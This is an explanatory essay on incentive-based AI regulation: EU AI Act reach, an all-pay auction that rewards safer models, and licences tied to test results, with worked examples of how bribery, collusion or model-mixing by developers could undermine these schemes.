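A developer could not avoid the EU AI Act by moving its headquarters, because the act covers models offered in the EU wherever their developer is based. It could instead keep a model out of the EU or release it there later. Long computing contracts may make a complete move expensive, but the developer could still choose where to sell.

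Competitors outside a scheme can also make it less attractive. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will host embedded evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. A regulator that demanded delays might therefore face more resistance than one that demanded only access for auditors.

Even if every developer stayed, an outside party offering a bribe could be based abroad. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* lists cross-border deployment and conflicting jurisdictions among the obstacles to enforcement. International agreements could help investigators trace a payment, but a foreign state that paid the bribe would have little reason to cooperate.

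### An auction for safer models

Bornstein and colleagues propose a way to make developers compete on safety. A regulator blocks any model below a minimum level of safety, as under an ordinary standard. It then pairs the remaining models at random and gives a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval, to the developer of the safer model in each pair.

Economists call this an all-pay auction because every bidder pays, including the losers. Here, a developer's bid is the money it spends on making its model safer, which it cannot recover if the model loses. Let p be the cost of reaching the minimum, v the value of the bonus to a developer, and F(v) the share of competitors that value the bonus less. Bornstein and colleagues show that the developer's best bid is

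p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z)dz

Suppose the minimum costs $20 million to reach and the bonus is worth between $0 and $10 million to different developers, with every value equally likely. A developer that values the bonus at $8 million has an 80% chance of winning it, so it expects to gain $6.4 million. Its best bid is $23.2 million, which is $3.2 million more than it would spend on safety under a minimum standard alone.

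The bonus can also lead more developers to take part. If releasing the model were worth only 17 to this developer, it would not spend 20 to meet an ordinary standard. In the auction, its expected gain is 17 + 6.4 − 23.2 = 0.2, so it joins.

Bornstein and colleagues calculate that the auction raises participation by about 15% and spending on safety by about 20% compared with a minimum standard. These figures come from assumed distributions of developers' values, not from the behaviour of real companies. The model also assumes that more spending always buys more safety. The researchers ran a small test of this assumption by training image classifiers on more balanced data. Increasing the minority group's share from 5% to 50% reduced a measure of unfairness from 22.6 to 9.4.

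Financing a bidder is not necessarily harmful. Suppose an investor would gain 6 if a developer that values the bonus at 4 won it. The developer would spend 20.8 on its own, but if the investor promised it the 6 for winning, it would bid as if the bonus were worth 10 and spend 25. If the test results are honest, the investor has paid for a safer model. However, competitors that expected a well-funded bidder might give up on the bonus and do only the minimum.

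An outside party could also pay developers not to compete. Suppose only two developers take part and value the bonus at 8 and 4. If they bid honestly, they spend a combined 4 above the minimum, and the one that values the bonus more wins it. They could instead agree that one would do the minimum and the other very slightly more. The second would still win the bonus, and together they would save almost all of the 4.

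With eight developers, those two would have only a one-in-seven chance of meeting. Against other opponents, their low bids would usually lose, so the agreement would not be worthwhile. The auction therefore needs several independent developers, and cross-holdings reduce that number. A shareholder with stakes in both members of a pair would gain if either spent less. Google, for example, builds its own models and owns part of Anthropic, although there is no evidence that they have any such agreement.

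Tampering with the evidence does more damage. A developer that would otherwise spend 23.2 on safety could instead offer an evaluator up to that amount for a false score. An outside party that wanted an early release could add its own money. If half the participants cheated this way and always beat honest competitors, an honest developer's chance of winning would halve, and so would its optimal extra spending on safety.

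Bornstein and colleagues leave the design of the regulator's tests to future work. They suggest that developers give the regulator either a model's weights or remote access to the model, backed by audits and the threat of legal action. The regulator would have to protect those audits against bribery before it could rely on the auction.

### Licences that only safe developers want

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, first published in March 2026, describes a mechanism that does not need competition between developers. The regulator charges an entry fee and offers licences that cap a developer's earnings based on its test results. The aim is that every unsafe developer expects to lose money by entering and every safe one expects to profit.

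Suppose the fee is 15 and a licence lets a developer earn 250 if its model passes a test, but nothing if it fails. A developer whose unsafe model has a 6% chance of passing expects to earn 15, which only covers the fee, so it gains nothing by entering. A developer whose safe model has a 50% chance expects to earn 125. Only developers with safe models have a reason to enter, so the regulator does not need to inspect the inside of the models.

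Each model produces a distribution of test results, meaning the possible results and their probabilities. Under the paper's main theorem, a safety requirement can achieve this perfect sorting if and only if the distributions it deems unacceptable form a closed, convex set, which statisticians call a credal set. The set is convex if any random mixture of unacceptable distributions is also unacceptable, and closed if it includes its boundary.

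A mixture of models can meet a standard that each model fails alone. Suppose a regulator requires a model to refuse at least 75% of dangerous requests in both biology and cybersecurity. A model that refuses 100% in biology and 60% in cybersecurity fails, and so does a model with the reverse scores. But a developer that sent each request to one of the two at random, with equal probability, would refuse 80% in each field and pass without improving either model.

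The regulator cannot close this loophole by changing the licence. A mixture's expected earnings are the average of those of its parts, so if neither model can recover the fee, the mixture cannot either. A licence that keeps out both models must therefore keep out the mixture too. But it would also keep out an honest developer whose single model refused 80% in each field, because that model's test results would look the same as the mixture's.

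The theorem therefore creates a problem for safety checklists where failing any one item means failing overall. A regulator could use a weighted average of the scores instead, but a model could then make up for a dangerous weakness in one field with a good score in another. Alternatively, the regulator could exclude all mixtures of unacceptable results, but this would turn away some acceptable models.

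The paper illustrates its licences with models that classify pictures of birds. In the training data, most waterbirds appeared in front of water, so a model could learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. The regulator's licence had a fee of 15 and a cap of 250. After an initial 300 test results, the licence of a model trained to rely less on the background grew to the cap. The licence of a model that often relied on the background never grew enough to recover the fee.

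An outside party can upset this sorting without tampering with the test, just by paying part of the fee. In the earlier licence example, suppose a supplier would gain 250 if the unsafe model passed. With a 6% chance of a pass, the supplier expects to gain 15, so it could offer the developer 10 towards the fee. The developer would then pay only 5 itself for an expected 15 from the licence, and the supplier would also be ahead on average.

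To prevent this, the fee has to satisfy

fee ≥ chance of a false pass × (developer's gain + outside parties' gain)

The fee would need to double to 30, or the regulator would need a stricter test that unsafe models pass only 3% of the time. Either change could exclude some safe developers. For example, a safe developer with a 10% chance of passing expects to earn 25, so it would pay a fee of 15 but not 30. The regulator can limit what the developer earns from its licence, but it has no similar control over the supplier's profits or the developer's share price.

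The paper assumes that each developer acts alone, but acknowledges that developers may coordinate in ways the model does not include. It also warns that making developers bear the burden of proof could raise the cost of entry and strengthen large companies. A higher fee to deter outside parties would add to that problem.

Tampering gives the bribers much more. Suppose a bribed evaluator raises the unsafe model's chance of passing from 6% to 90%. The developer's expected earnings and the supplier's expected gain each rise by 210, so together they could pay up to 420 for the false evidence. The theorem does not protect against this, because it concerns the distribution of results that the regulator receives, and the evaluator has replaced an unacceptable distribution with an acceptable one.

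When the regulator collects results over time, small changes to them can be enough to inflate a licence's value. In one version of the mechanism, each new result multiplies that value by a number slightly above or below one. If tampering made the value grow by 1% per result, it would rise from the fee of 15 to the cap of 250 after about 283 results. No single result would have to look unusual, so inspectors might need to recheck many of them to notice the bias.
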